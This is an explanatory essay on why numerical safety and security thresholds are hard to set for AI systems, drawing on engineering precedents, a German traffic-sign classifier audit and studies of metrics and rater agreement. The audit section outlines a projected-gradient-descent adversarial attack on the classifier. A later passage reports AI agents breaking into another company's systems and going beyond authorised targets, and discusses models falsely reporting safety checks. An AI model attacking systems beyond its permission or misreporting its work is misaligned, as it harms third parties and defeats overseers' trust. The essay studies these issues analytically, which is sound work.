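# Why quantitative safety and security thresholds are hard to set for AI systems that replicate complex human behaviour

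## Where established safety thresholds get their numbers

A safety threshold is a value, fixed in advance, that separates acceptable from unacceptable and triggers a decision. A crane driver refuses a load above the rated weight. An aviation regulator refuses to certify an aircraft if its control system would fail too often. Security engineers likewise reject encryption keys that are too short.

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do things that people do, such as reading road signs, driving cars, holding conversations and writing code. Developers build most of them by machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples rather than from hand-written rules. Regulators, buyers and developers want a number that settles whether such a system is safe and secure enough, but for most of this behaviour they have no agreed number. Older fields of engineering do have such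 numbers, and how engineers set them explains much of why it is hard to do the same for AI.

### The four parts of a usable threshold

Ordinary structural steel starts to stretch permanently at a stress of about 250 newtons per square millimetre. A steel rod that holds up a hoist and has a cross-section of 100 square millimetres therefore starts to stretch permanently at a load of about 25,000 newtons, the weight of two and a half tonnes. The designer divides that load by a safety factor, say 1.5, and stamps the rod with a rated load of about 16,700 newtons.

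That stamp works because it has four parts: a quantity (the pulling force on the rod), a scale that any laboratory can reproduce (the newton), a limit (16,700), and a test procedure with stated conditions. In the test, a machine pulls a sample of the steel at a set speed and at room temperature until it yields. The conditions matter because the same steel loses about half its strength at 600 degrees Celsius. Engineers use the term "operating conditions" for the circumstances in which a system is meant to work and for which they claim that a test result holds.

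In nuclear regulation, a safety limit can depend heavily on how often a fault is expected to occur. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Great Britain's nuclear regulator, has set dose limits for people outside a plant during faults that the designers planned for. The limits are in millisieverts, a unit of radiation dose weighted for its effect on the body. The limit is 1 millisievert for faults that start more often than once in 1,000 years, 10 for those that start between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 years, and 100 for rarer faults. Quoting "100 millisieverts" without the frequency would therefore overstate the limit for the most frequent faults by a factor of 100.

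### A limit from a physical relation

The rod's threshold comes from a relation between force and stretch that anyone can measure. Limits on exposure to poisons and radiation often come from a similar relation, the dose-response curve, which shows the share of people harmed at each dose. The regulator decides what share is acceptable and reads the dose off the curve.

The usual assumption for radiation is that risk rises in proportion to dose, with roughly a 5 per cent lifetime chance of fatal cancer for each sievert (1,000 millisieverts). One millisievert then carries a risk of about 1 in 20,000. A risk of one in a million corresponds to 0.02 millisieverts, which is also the annual dose that ONR's 2014 principles give as the lower benchmark for a person living off the site. In July 2026 ONR (2026) proposed raising this benchmark to 0.1 millisieverts, after looking at likely doses around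 existing and modern sites and at how accurately such small doses can be measured. Under the same assumption, the proposed benchmark carries a risk of about 1 in 200,000.

The straight line is itself an assumption at such low doses, where the extra cancers are too few to detect among the ordinary ones, and radiation scientists argue about it. Still, even people who dislike the new benchmark can use the curve to estimate, in the regulator's own units, how many deaths the change might cause.

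### A limit from the failure record

No curve tells an engineer how rarely an airliner's control system ought to kill its passengers. Here regulators have gone to the accident record.

The Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which advises manufacturers on how to show that aircraft systems are safe, gives the current American figures. A failure condition counts as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Its average probability should be "on the order of" one in a billion per flight-hour, or less. The corresponding figure is one in ten million for hazardous failure conditions, which could kill or seriously injure a few people, and one in a hundred thousand for major ones, which significantly reduce safety margins. The one-in-a-billion figure applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, though people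 often repeat it as a target for the whole aircraft. The FAA adds that none of these values are accident-rate goals.

The figure goes back to the Concorde programme in the 1960s and took four steps:

1. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours.
2. They estimated, roughly, that 10 per cent of those accidents came from the design of aircraft systems. That gave one per ten million hours for all system failures together.
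3. Adding up the probabilities of every hazard turned out to be impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions.
4. They shared the allowance out equally: 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour.

Only the first input has strong support in the record. The second is a rough estimate, and the third is a convenient round number. The FAA has left the resulting values unchanged because aircraft built under its guidance have proved acceptably safe in service. That experience supports the guidance as a whole more than it supports the number, since the guidance also includes a rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure.

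Engineers calculate a failure rate of one in a billion per flight hour from the failure rates of parts. They don't test it directly, because a single aircraft would have to fly day and night for about 114,000 years to log a billion hours. If the main part fails once per million hours, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its backup has already silently failed, the chance of losing both is one in a billion per hour, provided that the failures are independent. This calculation requires parts with known failure rates.

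British nuclear regulation uses a different measure, the yearly risk of death to one person. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, repeats limits that go back decades. A risk above 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public, or 1 in 1,000 for a worker, is unacceptable. A risk below 1 in 1,000,000 is "broadly acceptable" for either. Between these levels, the operator may carry on but must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Regulators based the limit for workers on the risks in other trades. When they drew up the scheme, 1 in 1,000 was about the highest yearly risk that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted, comparable to the risk for coalface miners or roofworkers.

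*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the public limits "per plant-year", which would describe the risk from one plant. ONR's own text applies them to one person's yearly risk from all sources, so for someone living near two plants, a single limit covers the risk from both. ONR also writes that its risk framework, which includes these limits, has no legal status and serves to direct inspectors' attention, while the law imposes the duty to do what is reasonably practicable.

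The aviation and nuclear industries both lack reliable probabilities for some kinds of human error, and this is the gap that matters most for AI. The FAA considers it infeasible, at present, to put numbers on flight crew errors. Instead, pilots, engineers and human-factors specialists judge whether a crew would notice a warning and could respond in time. If they think so, the analysis assumes that the crew responds. The FAA also exempts evacuation equipment such as escape slides from its probability rules, because too many different things can lead to an evacuation to estimate how likely the scenarios are. It asks for particular design features or specific reliability tests instead. Nuclear analysts have fair estimates for slips and lapses, but much poorer ones for operators who misunderstand the state of their plant, as happened at Three Mile Island.

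The one-in-a-billion figure covers failures of pumps, valves and circuits. It assumes a competent human, whose errors are not part of the calculation. When a machine takes over the human's judgement, the calculation has to include errors of judgement too, but the established method has no failure rate for them.

### A limit from an agreed standard

Cryptographers use a third method, measuring a cipher's strength by the work an attacker must do to break it. They express this work in bits, where a strength of *n* bits means about 2ⁿ operations, so each extra bit doubles the work.

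The American cipher DES had a 56-bit key, which allows about 7 × 10¹⁶ possible keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine that tried about 90 billion keys a second and found the right one in 56 hours. A 128-bit key allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. A billion machines, each trying a trillion keys a second, would need around 11 billion years to try them all. The American standards institute NIST has set the minimum for government use at 112 bits. Because the scale is a count of operations, engineers can calculate how long an attack at that minimum would take on hardware they could buy.

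The count holds only if nobody has a better attack than the best one published. For ciphers such as AES, the best published attacks barely improve on trying every key. RSA, another widely used system, depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Mathematicians know considerable shortcuts for factoring, so a 2,048-bit RSA key is rated at only about 112 bits of strength. A large quantum computer would reduce that much further. The number also covers only the cipher, not other risks such as a clerk writing down the password.

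Counting the possible keys no longer measures security once an attacker can do something other than search through them. ONR regulates both the safety and the security of nuclear sites, but it does not apply its numerical framework to security. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) explains that the threat comes from an intelligent adversary whose planned actions are "not amenable to numerical risk estimation" in the way that many safety concerns are. Inspectors instead consider the state's assessment of current threats, the attractiveness and vulnerability of the target, and the harm that could follow. Certification schemes for security products do use some numbers, scoring an attack by the time, skill and equipment it takes.

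An attacker who tries to talk a chatbot into misbehaving is much more like the intruder at the reactor fence than like somebody searching for a cipher key. The attacker and the key searcher both try one string of characters after another, but cleverness may shorten the attacker's search from a million attempts to three, while it hardly shortens the search for a good cipher's key.

### Software never had a failure rate to meet

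IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety functions carried out by electronics and software, grades these functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, and sets a numerical target for dangerous failures at each level. It uses one scale for functions that rarely have to act, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for those that act often or continuously.

| Level | Probability of failure each time the function has to act | Dangerous failures per hour, frequent or continuous use |
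|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, has levels A to D. Engineers set the level by judging how badly a malfunction could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and how well the driver could still control the car. At level D, the target for hardware is fewer than one dangerous failure in a hundred million hours.

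Adler and Klaes (2022) point out in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* that the numerical targets apply only to random hardware faults. A relay or a memory chip wears out at an unpredictable moment, but a large batch of them fails at a steady rate, which can be used in calculations. A programming mistake, however, is in every copy of the program from the first day and causes a failure whenever a particular input triggers it. The standards call such a fault systematic, and Adler and Klaes note that all software faults fall into this category.

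For software, the safety level determines which methods developers should use. The standards list techniques, such as coding rules, reviews and kinds of test, and recommend more of them, or stricter ones, as the level rises. Aviation takes a similar approach. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible, and manufacturers don't have to show by testing that flight software fails less than once in a billion hours. They can rely on "development assurance", a disciplined way of writing down requirements, checking them and verifying the design against them. The more severe a possible failure, the more rigorous that work must be.

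Adler and Klaes compare the SIL 4 target of one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands with the error rates of machine-learned classifiers on common tasks, which they put at between one in ten and one in a thousand. The classifier figures are from 2022 and depend heavily on the task. More importantly, conventional software never had to demonstrate that it met the SIL 4 target, so the classifiers are in one respect better documented, because someone has at least measured their error rates.

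When conventional software had no failure rate, engineers could rely on a written specification, against which a reviewer could check the code, and on methods they had used for decades and learned to trust. Learned software has, so far, less to rely on. Adler and Klaes doubt that new tables of methods for machine learning, graded by SIL like the old ones, would work. The new methods ought to be as effective as the old ones at the same level, but the standards contain no measure of how effective the old ones are, so there is nothing to match. Nor has the profession agreed on what the new methods should be. The Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, found no generally agreed norms of good safety practice for AI when it surveyed the matter in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024).

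### The objection that every threshold is a convention

The established numbers may now seem less solid. The safety factor on the rod is partly professional habit. The figure of a hundred failure conditions on Concorde was an assumption made to save work. ONR proposes to multiply a benchmark by five. According to its *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce called for a review of guidance with revised tolerability of risk, and ONR intends to update its risk framework again once a government expert panel has reported. Koessler and colleagues add that the choice of a type of criterion may reflect an ethical viewpoint that people rarely spell out. For example, a limit on expected harm leans towards general welfare, while a rule that the people exposed must consent leans towards individual rights. If thresholds are entirely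 value judgements, AI regulators could simply make their own.

In the older fields, the value judgement is confined to one of the four parts, so the conclusion doesn't follow, though the premise is largely right. A campaigner who finds a limit of 0.1 millisieverts too lax and an operator who finds it too strict agree on what a millisievert is, and can get the same reading from the same meter at the same fence. They disagree about the limit, and a public consultation is a reasonable way to settle that.

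Suppose a developer promises that a chatbot will give harmful answers in no more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. The limit may be sensible, but people can disagree about which answers are harmful. A frank answer about the lethal dose of a painkiller is necessary for a nurse and dangerous for a suicidal teenager, and the chatbot may be unable to tell which of them is asking. Two careful readers of the same transcripts will therefore count different numbers of harmful answers. Harmful answers also differ in severity. One that helps a poisoner surely outweighs many that are merely rude, but there is no agreed way to weigh them against each other. If the developer later reports that the count has halved, it is hard to tell how the amount of harm has changed.

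Safety thresholds in engineering and AI differ in degree, though I would not call the difference small. Aviation engineers also use judgement when they decide whether a failure causes a "significant" or a "large" reduction in safety margins, and some outcomes of AI systems, such as deaths per mile driven, have units as good as any in engineering. But engineers who disagree about how to classify a borderline failure still agree on what a crash is.

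A difficulty with specification underlies the disputes over quantity and scale. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe certification as requiring a correct and complete specification before a system goes into operation. Their running example is an automatic emergency brake. Where *S* is the set of safe situations, the brake is safe if, starting from any situation in *S*, it always leaves the car in a situation that is also in *S*, or in symbols EB(*S*) ⊆ *S*. *S* is hard to write down because it would have to cover every road, every kind of light and weather, a cyclist carrying a ladder and a child stepping out from behind a van. Rueß and Burton call such an environment an open context, one that nobody can specify fully enough to define the desired behaviour for each set of conditions.

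The term "semantic gap" refers to the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification describes. One of its several causes is specific to machines that take over from people. Designers give these machines decisions that people used to make by intuition or ethical judgement, and nobody had needed to write down how. For example, a driving instructor can recognise careful driving without being able to define it.

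A system that replicates human behaviour therefore tends to lack two things that the rod, the valve and the cipher all have: a bounded range of inputs and a complete account of the right output. It may lack one more than the other. In conversation, the right output is often a matter of opinion. In driving, traffic law determines part of it, and the rest depends on courtesy and good sense. For a traffic sign reader, the easiest of the three cases, the right output is seldom in doubt because each sign has a legal meaning. But nobody can list all the ways that stickers, shadows and snow might change how a sign looks.

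## A worked audit: pass or fail for a traffic sign reader

In 2022 three German organisations carried out a trial audit of a program that reads traffic signs. They were the government's cyber-security authority (the Federal Office for Information Security, or BSI), the car-parts maker ZF, and the test laboratory TÜV Informationstechnik. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, 2023) describes the audit in enough detail to show where nearly every number came from.

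ISO 26262 covers the safety of road vehicles and UN Regulation 155 covers their cyber security, but neither deals with the weaknesses specific to learned software. The team therefore wrote 50 requirements, partly by adapting recommendations in ISO 26262. It tried out three of them on a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers adjusted during training.

### The system under test

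The team compared ten uses of AI in cars, including collision avoidance, lane keeping and driver monitoring. It wanted one that mattered for safety and that someone could realistically attack, but was also cheap to build and simple to audit. It narrowed these to three and chose the traffic sign assistant, which shows the driver the signs currently in force. This was the least important of the three for safety, but because it was simple, the team could test more requirements with the resources it had.

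In a real car, a camera films the road, one program finds the signs and cuts them out of the picture, and a second program, the classifier, names each one. The team built only the classifier. They trained ResNet-18, a network design from 2015, on a public collection of photographs from 2011 that covers 43 kinds of German sign. Developers often add artificially darkened, blurred or rainy pictures to the training set to make a network more robust, but the team did not. Von Twickel (2023) reports in *Towards Secure AI Systems*, a talk he gave for BSI, that the classifier was right more than 99 per cent of the time on ordinary pictures.

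The team built this textbook network for the audit, and it was already dated at the time. Its scores are a poor guide to the sign readers in cars sold then or now. The procedure is less dated, because it would be the same for a newer network.

### Requirement 7, in the rain and under attack

For each requirement, the audit takes three steps:

1. The auditor selects any parameters that the requirement leaves open and gives a rationale for them.
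2. The auditor describes the procedure, which is either a test that produces a score or a review of documents and other evidence.
3. The auditor gives a verdict of pass or fail.

Requirement 7 reads in full: "The performance shall be compliant to the allowed worst-case error." The team based it partly on ISO 26262's recommendations for stress tests and fault injection, in which engineers overload a system or break part of it on purpose. Electrical hardware often has a natural worst case, such as a cut wire or the highest voltage the supply can deliver. Weather and attackers have no such limit, so somebody has to decide how bad the worst case is. The requirement also doesn't specify what to measure or how much error to allow.

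The team chose to measure accuracy, the share of signs that the classifier names correctly. It set the pass mark at above 90 per cent and took heavy rain as the worst case. Its one-sentence rationale is that the car drives in Germany, where heavy rain is common, and that 90 per cent accuracy still makes the assistance system reliable enough. A common condition is an odd choice for a worst case, since snow stuck to the face of a sign would surely be worse.

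The team then used an image-editing library to add heavy rain to 2,580 pictures. The classifier named 2,031 of them correctly, or 78.7 per cent. It needed 2,323 to pass, so it failed. The simulated rain had raised the error rate from under 1 per cent to about 21 per cent.

Next the team tested the same requirement against an attacker instead of the weather. BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area* gives the example of a stop sign altered so that the AI system reads it as a 100 km/h speed limit. The team used a standard method called projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacking program uses the network's internal numbers to work out how to change each pixel to increase the error, makes a small change in that direction, and repeats. If the total change exceeds a fixed maximum, called the perturbation budget, the program trims it back.

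The team set the budget at 0.3 but did not state how it measured the change or on what scale, so the altered signs may have looked almost normal or badly distorted. The classifier named 552 of the 2,580 pictures correctly (21.4 per cent) and failed again.

PGD edits the digital image, so a real attacker would need access to the image inside the car's computer. A physical attack, such as putting a sticker on the sign, doesn't require that access. Alagarswamy and colleagues consider physical attacks the larger threat and more important to test.

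### Measured numbers and chosen numbers

| Number | Measured or chosen | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark: above 90 per cent correct | Chosen | An example, with a one-sentence rationale |
| Strength of the simulated rain | Chosen | A setting in an image-editing library |
| Perturbation budget: 0.3 | Chosen | An example, with no rationale |
| Test pictures: 2,580 | Chosen | Probably 60 for each of the 43 kinds of sign |
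| Correct in rain: 2,031 | Measured | A count |
| Correct under attack: 552 | Measured | A count |

The two counts are the most reliable numbers in the table. Repeating the test with the same network, pictures and settings would give much the same counts, though a different set of 2,580 pictures would change them slightly.

Alagarswamy and colleagues write that their choice of metric and pass mark "only serves as an example" and that in real use it "requires a rationale from domain experts". They also want experts to judge whether the strength and structure of the simulated raindrops are realistic.

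The verdicts depend on those choices. With a pass mark of 75 per cent, the classifier would have passed in the rain and failed under attack, but with 20 per cent it would have passed both times. The procedure allows either mark, since auditors must give a rationale but there is no standard for judging whether it is good. Two careful auditors could therefore follow all three steps and reach opposite verdicts on the same network.

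The team aimed to show that an auditor can turn a vague requirement into a test that a computer can run, and they did. They never tried to derive the 90 per cent figure, so it would be unfair to call it a failed derivation. Alagarswamy and colleagues rated Requirement 7 as highly testable, but also as needing major work to adapt to each new use. Both ratings seem right, and most of that work goes into the first step.

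An expert seeking a better basis for the pass mark would have to look beyond the classifier. A car films the same sign many times as it approaches. Suppose the system takes five pictures and accepts a name if at least three of them agree on it. If each picture has a 79 per cent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the system gets about 93 per cent of signs right and passes. In practice the errors would not be independent, because the same wet, dim sign is in all five pictures, so the true figure would be lower. The car might also fail to find some signs in heavy rain. The team's test did not cover finding signs, even though they had classed Requirement 7 as a requirement on the entire system.

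The right pass mark also depends on what the car does with the reading. A driver who sees an odd speed limit on the dashboard can look at the road and ignore the display. If the car sets its own speed from the signs and passes 30 of them an hour, 90 per cent accuracy means an average of three wrong readings in that time.

The safety levels in ISO 26262 do not settle what accuracy to require. Alagarswamy and colleagues suggest that a sign reader feeding a speed controller might fall under level A, the lowest of the four. But they mark Requirement 7 as "highly recommended" at every level from A to D, so an auditor cannot use the level to set the required accuracy. They accept that this accuracy may have to change with the degree of automation, the operating conditions and any safeguards elsewhere in the system, but they give no rule for how much.

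Experts could probably quantify the rain more easily than the attacker. Meteorologists measure rain in millimetres per hour and know how often each intensity occurs in Germany. Engineers could film real signs in measured rain and adjust the simulation until its pictures match. The simulated rain would then have a unit and a scale, like the load on a steel rod, and experts could discuss where to set the limit.

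No record of attacks is comparable to rainfall measurements. BSI handled 107 reports of vehicle vulnerabilities and incidents between February 2024 and March 2025, according to its announcement in Silicon Saxony's *BSI: Cyber security in road traffic* (2025). Most cases required physical access to the affected part or at least proximity to the vehicle, and BSI considered criminal use of the vulnerabilities rather rare. It described manipulated inputs to AI components as a new source of risk. Such a record gives an expert almost no basis for defending a budget of 0.3 over one of 0.1. Even a long record would be an uncertain guide, since attackers change their methods when defences improve.

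### Two requirements without a pass mark

Under Requirement 30, the training, test and evaluation datasets must be independent. Otherwise a network could score well by memorising training pictures. There was no parameter to set, so the team skipped the first step. It checked the documentation and the code and found that the pictures had been split into three sets with no overlap before training began. It therefore judged the sets to be independent and gave a pass.

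The team needed judgement for this, but no number. The training photographs in the German collection come from video, in runs of 30 frames of the same sign, so neighbouring frames are separate files that show nearly the same picture. Alagarswamy and colleagues warn against spreading images of one scene across different sets. They want images from a different recording instead, for example of another scene or in other weather, but an auditor still has to decide how different the recording must be.

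Requirement 33 calls for explanations of the network's decisions, so that an auditor can compare how the network works with how its designers meant it to. The team wrote the parameter in words, stating that the decision must depend on the sign's figure, colours or shape. It then applied Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced a decision, to 60 random pictures of each kind of sign. The highlighted areas lay mainly in the centre of the picture, where the sign is. The team looked through all the pictures, found similar results, and gave a pass.

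This is weaker evidence than a count of errors. Grad-CAM shows where in the picture the network found its information, but not what that information was. A network that reads the figure on a sign and one that relies on a scratch in the same place could produce similar highlights. The team also didn't decide in advance how much background influence would count as a fail. Alagarswamy and colleagues mention that an automatic test could check whether a decision uses "a certain amount of background information", but somebody would have to choose that amount, and it would be no easier to justify than the 90 per cent.

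The classifier that passed this inspection also misread more than a fifth of the signs in the rain, so a pass on Requirement 33 gives little reassurance about Requirement 7. The verdict on Requirement 7 is easier to dispute, which is an advantage. A critic can propose a different pass mark and recalculate the result, or propose a different rain setting and rerun the test. To dispute the verdict on Requirement 33, a critic would have to go through 2,580 highlighted pictures and form a separate opinion.

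### From the audit to a guideline

Before this audit, *Robustness testing of AI systems* (2021), a case study of traffic sign recognition, had concluded that AI in safety-critical uses would need a standardised method and concrete test criteria, and that compliance should be compulsory. It also called for research into defences that still work when attackers know about them and adapt.

When the audit project began, a BSI official said testing standards for such systems "cannot be developed on paper", eeNews Europe reported in *R&D project develops security guidelines for AI applications in cars*. BSI first wanted partners with practical experience, and then a modular technical guideline that could serve as a basis for the UN's international vehicle rules.

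A second project, AIMobilityAudit, was meant to help put safety checks for AI in automated driving into practice and to produce concrete test criteria, according to B2B Cyber Security. Von Twickel listed its plans in 2023: more complex systems, products from industry, tests of existing defences, and a technical guideline for approving vehicles.

In January 2025, BSI took its *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements in Automotive* (2025) to a UN working party on automated vehicles in Geneva. The register GlobalAutoRegs lists the document on the meeting's agenda in *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles*. BSI dated the guideline 20 January, the day the meeting opened. The deadline for official documents had passed in October, so the guideline was material for discussion, not a draft regulation.

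The title BSI chose suggests a shift in emphasis from supplying test criteria to explaining how to derive them. *Digital attack surfaces in the car*, a blog post by the consultancy Advisori, also describes the outcome of AIMobilityAudit as a process for deriving and evaluating test criteria. It adds that significant gaps remain in standards and in putting verifiable requirements into practice. A blog by a firm that sells security advice is weak support, but its description fits the 2022 audit, where the team had a workable procedure but no basis for the numbers.

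BSI has since drafted general audit criteria for AI systems, which the consultancy usd describes as a baseline independent of any one application. Work on vehicles at the UN, meanwhile, has gone back to more basic questions. Germany and the United Kingdom proposed an informal working group on AI in March 2025, and the group had an agenda for its first session that August, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Discussion Topic*. The meeting record attached to UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence informal group status report to GRVA* shows that the group's American co-chair reported progress in January 2026 on terms and definitions and on a collection of use cases. The Canadian representative welcomed the work but encouraged the experts to engage with industry and not to regard regulation as mature enough yet.

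## Turning behaviour into a number

The auditors of the traffic sign reader wanted to know whether it would work reliably for a driver in heavy rain, so they measured its accuracy. Social scientists call the property someone wants to know about the construct. The metric is the rule that turns observed behaviour into a number used to represent that property. Even for a sign reader, accuracy represents reliability only roughly, because it treats misreading a stop sign as a 100 km/h limit and misreading a 70 as an 80 as equal errors.

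Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, uses two tests from the social sciences to assess a metric. Validity is the extent to which the metric reflects the concept it is meant to measure, and reliability is the consistency of its results. For example, criminal history is a common indicator of the risk that a person will reoffend. Clerks can count convictions reliably, but the count also depends on where the police patrol, so it may not be a valid measure of that risk.

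### A detector that always answers "no"

Even a simple metric such as accuracy can mislead. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) begins with an app claimed to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8 per cent accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program could score about as well by answering "no melanoma" every time.

Suppose 200 in every 100,000 moles are melanomas. The table compares the program that always answers "no" with two invented detectors. Detector A rarely flags a mole, while detector B flags any that looks even slightly suspicious.

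| | Always "no" | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found (true positives) | 0 | 100 | 190 |
| Melanomas missed (false negatives) | 200 | 100 | 10 |
| False alarms (false positives) | 0 | 50 | 1,810 |
| Harmless moles cleared (true negatives) | 99,800 | 99,750 | 97,990 |
| Accuracy: share of all answers that are right | 99.80% | 99.85% | 98.18% |
| Recall: share of melanomas found | 0% | 50% | 95% |
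| Precision: share of alarms that are right | no alarms | 67% | 9.5% |

A has the highest accuracy and B the lowest, below a program that never finds a melanoma. B has by far the highest recall, but A has higher precision than B.

To choose between A and B, somebody has to decide how bad a missed melanoma is compared with a false alarm. Accuracy treats the two as equally bad. If one missed melanoma is as bad as *U* false alarms, the total harm from errors, measured in false alarms, is 100*U* + 50 for A and 10*U* + 1,810 for B, so B is better once *U* exceeds about 20. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that even the assumption that *U* has a correct value is ethically contestable, because it measures a patient's death and a wasted appointment on the same scale.

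Developers often combine precision and recall into a single figure, the F-score. A setting called β controls the weight of recall. With β at its usual value of 1, the F-score is 0.57 for A and 0.17 for B. With β at 2, which people often describe as making recall twice as important, A still scores higher, at 0.53 to B's 0.34. B scores higher only when β exceeds about 3.1. A reader told that a detector has an F-score of 0.53 can hardly work out what trade-off between deaths and false alarms that implies. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues consider it more transparent to report the metrics separately, but they note that developers then face the same choice in another form, since each metric needs its own pass mark.

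The choice of test pictures can also reverse the ranking. If both detectors behaved as before on a hospital collection where half the moles are melanomas, B's precision would be 98 per cent instead of 9.5, and its accuracy would be 97 per cent against 75 for A. B would then rank first on accuracy, where it previously came last. A collection with the right share of women and the right share of black patients may also contain very few black women, so a detector could fail them without much effect on its score.

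The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" but does not name a metric, so a developer could in principle present either detector as the more accurate one.

### Behaviour without an answer key

Every figure in the melanoma table depends on knowing which moles were melanomas, which a pathologist can establish by examining them. Software testers call whatever judges each test run an "oracle", and *Testing System Intelligence* (Sifakis, 2023) compares the oracles available for different systems. A program can check a flight controller against its safety properties, or a simulated self-driving car against formally written traffic rules. A person can tell a picture of a cat from one of a dog by undisputed criteria. Sifakis finds that only people using subjective criteria can judge ChatGPT, and that tests of it therefore provide no objective evidence.

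That conclusion is too broad for some of what chatbots do. If a chatbot writes a program, the tester can run it. The conclusion fits open-ended advice much better, because two reasonable people may want different answers to the same question.

Sifakis also argues that a test can settle only properties that are observable in a system's inputs and outputs. This makes deception hard to test for, since the usual definition includes an intention to mislead. A tester can still count the times a model reports running a safety check that, according to the computer's log, it didn't run. Each report can be checked against the log, but the count includes honest mistakes and misses any deception that consists entirely of true statements.

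Exceeding instructions is easier to turn into a number, because the tester can draw a boundary beforehand. In 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, built such a test after its AI agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so in 48 per cent of cases, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in none. The boundary makes scoring clear but narrows what the test measures. A model that stayed on the authorised target but deleted the user's files there would still get a perfect score. Another limitation is that OpenAI was testing its own product.

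Harmful advice has no such boundary. Testers usually ask people to read the replies and label them using a written definition. Because this is slow and expensive, many now use a second language model as the judge. It receives the definition and the conversation, and returns a label.

### How far raters agree

If two raters often label the same reply differently, the score depends on which of them the tester hired. The simplest check is the percentage of replies on which they agree, but that has the same weakness as accuracy in the melanoma example. When nearly all replies belong to one class, two raters will agree on most of them by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

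κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement, and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each rater assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

*MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests the safety of language models as mental health counsellors, provides a real case. A human annotator and a judge model both labelled 91 counselling replies and agreed on 86.8 per cent of them. The published percentages fit only one set of counts:

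| | Judge model: harmful | Judge model: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator: harmful | 75 | 7 | 82 |
| Annotator: not harmful | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 80 | 11 | 91 |

1. The raters agreed on 75 + 4 = 79 replies, so *p*ₒ = 79 ÷ 91 = 0.868.
2. By chance, both would have answered "harmful" in (82 ÷ 91) × (80 ÷ 91) = 0.792 of cases, and "not harmful" in (9 ÷ 91) × (11 ÷ 91) = 0.012. Together, *p*ₑ = 0.804.
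3. Kappa is therefore (0.868 − 0.804) ÷ (1 − 0.804), or about 0.33.

Had each rater called half the replies harmful, the same raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.74.

*MHSafeEval* describes the judge model's alignment with the annotators as strong, and the judge did catch 75 of the 82 replies that one annotator considered harmful. But a system passes a safety test on the basis of the replies that the judge clears, and the annotator considered 7 of the 11 cleared replies harmful. Eleven replies are a small sample, and kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label dominates. However, the comparison left out replies on which the annotator was neutral, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

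*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) gave three judge models identical instructions for labelling treatment advice. Their average kappa, which measures agreement, was 0.118. According to the paper, a common minimum for strong agreement is 0.60, and many textbooks recommend 0.80.

Other recent results are better, but they vary with the material. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test in South Asian languages, compared labels from the model GPT-4o with those from human annotators. Kappa was 0.71 for harmful instructions and 0.56 for tricky or ambiguous prompts. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared automated judges with one another, and one pair reached 0.66 while the other two pairs stayed below 0.5. Human raters agreed well in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), scoring 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic that can handle graded ratings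 and more than two raters. Even there, disagreement over one model's replies exceeded 20 per cent at the severe end of the scale, where agreement matters most for setting a safety limit.

Researchers differ on whether better methods could remove this disagreement among raters. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) attributes some of it to real ambiguity in the replies rather than to careless raters. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) traces some of it to systematic mistakes by annotators. It also finds that three language models working from one detailed definition were unanimous more often than three people. Both explanations can be true. If a detailed definition says that the lethal dose of a painkiller always counts as harmful information, raters will agree, but a nurse who needs the figure may still think the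 definition is wrong.

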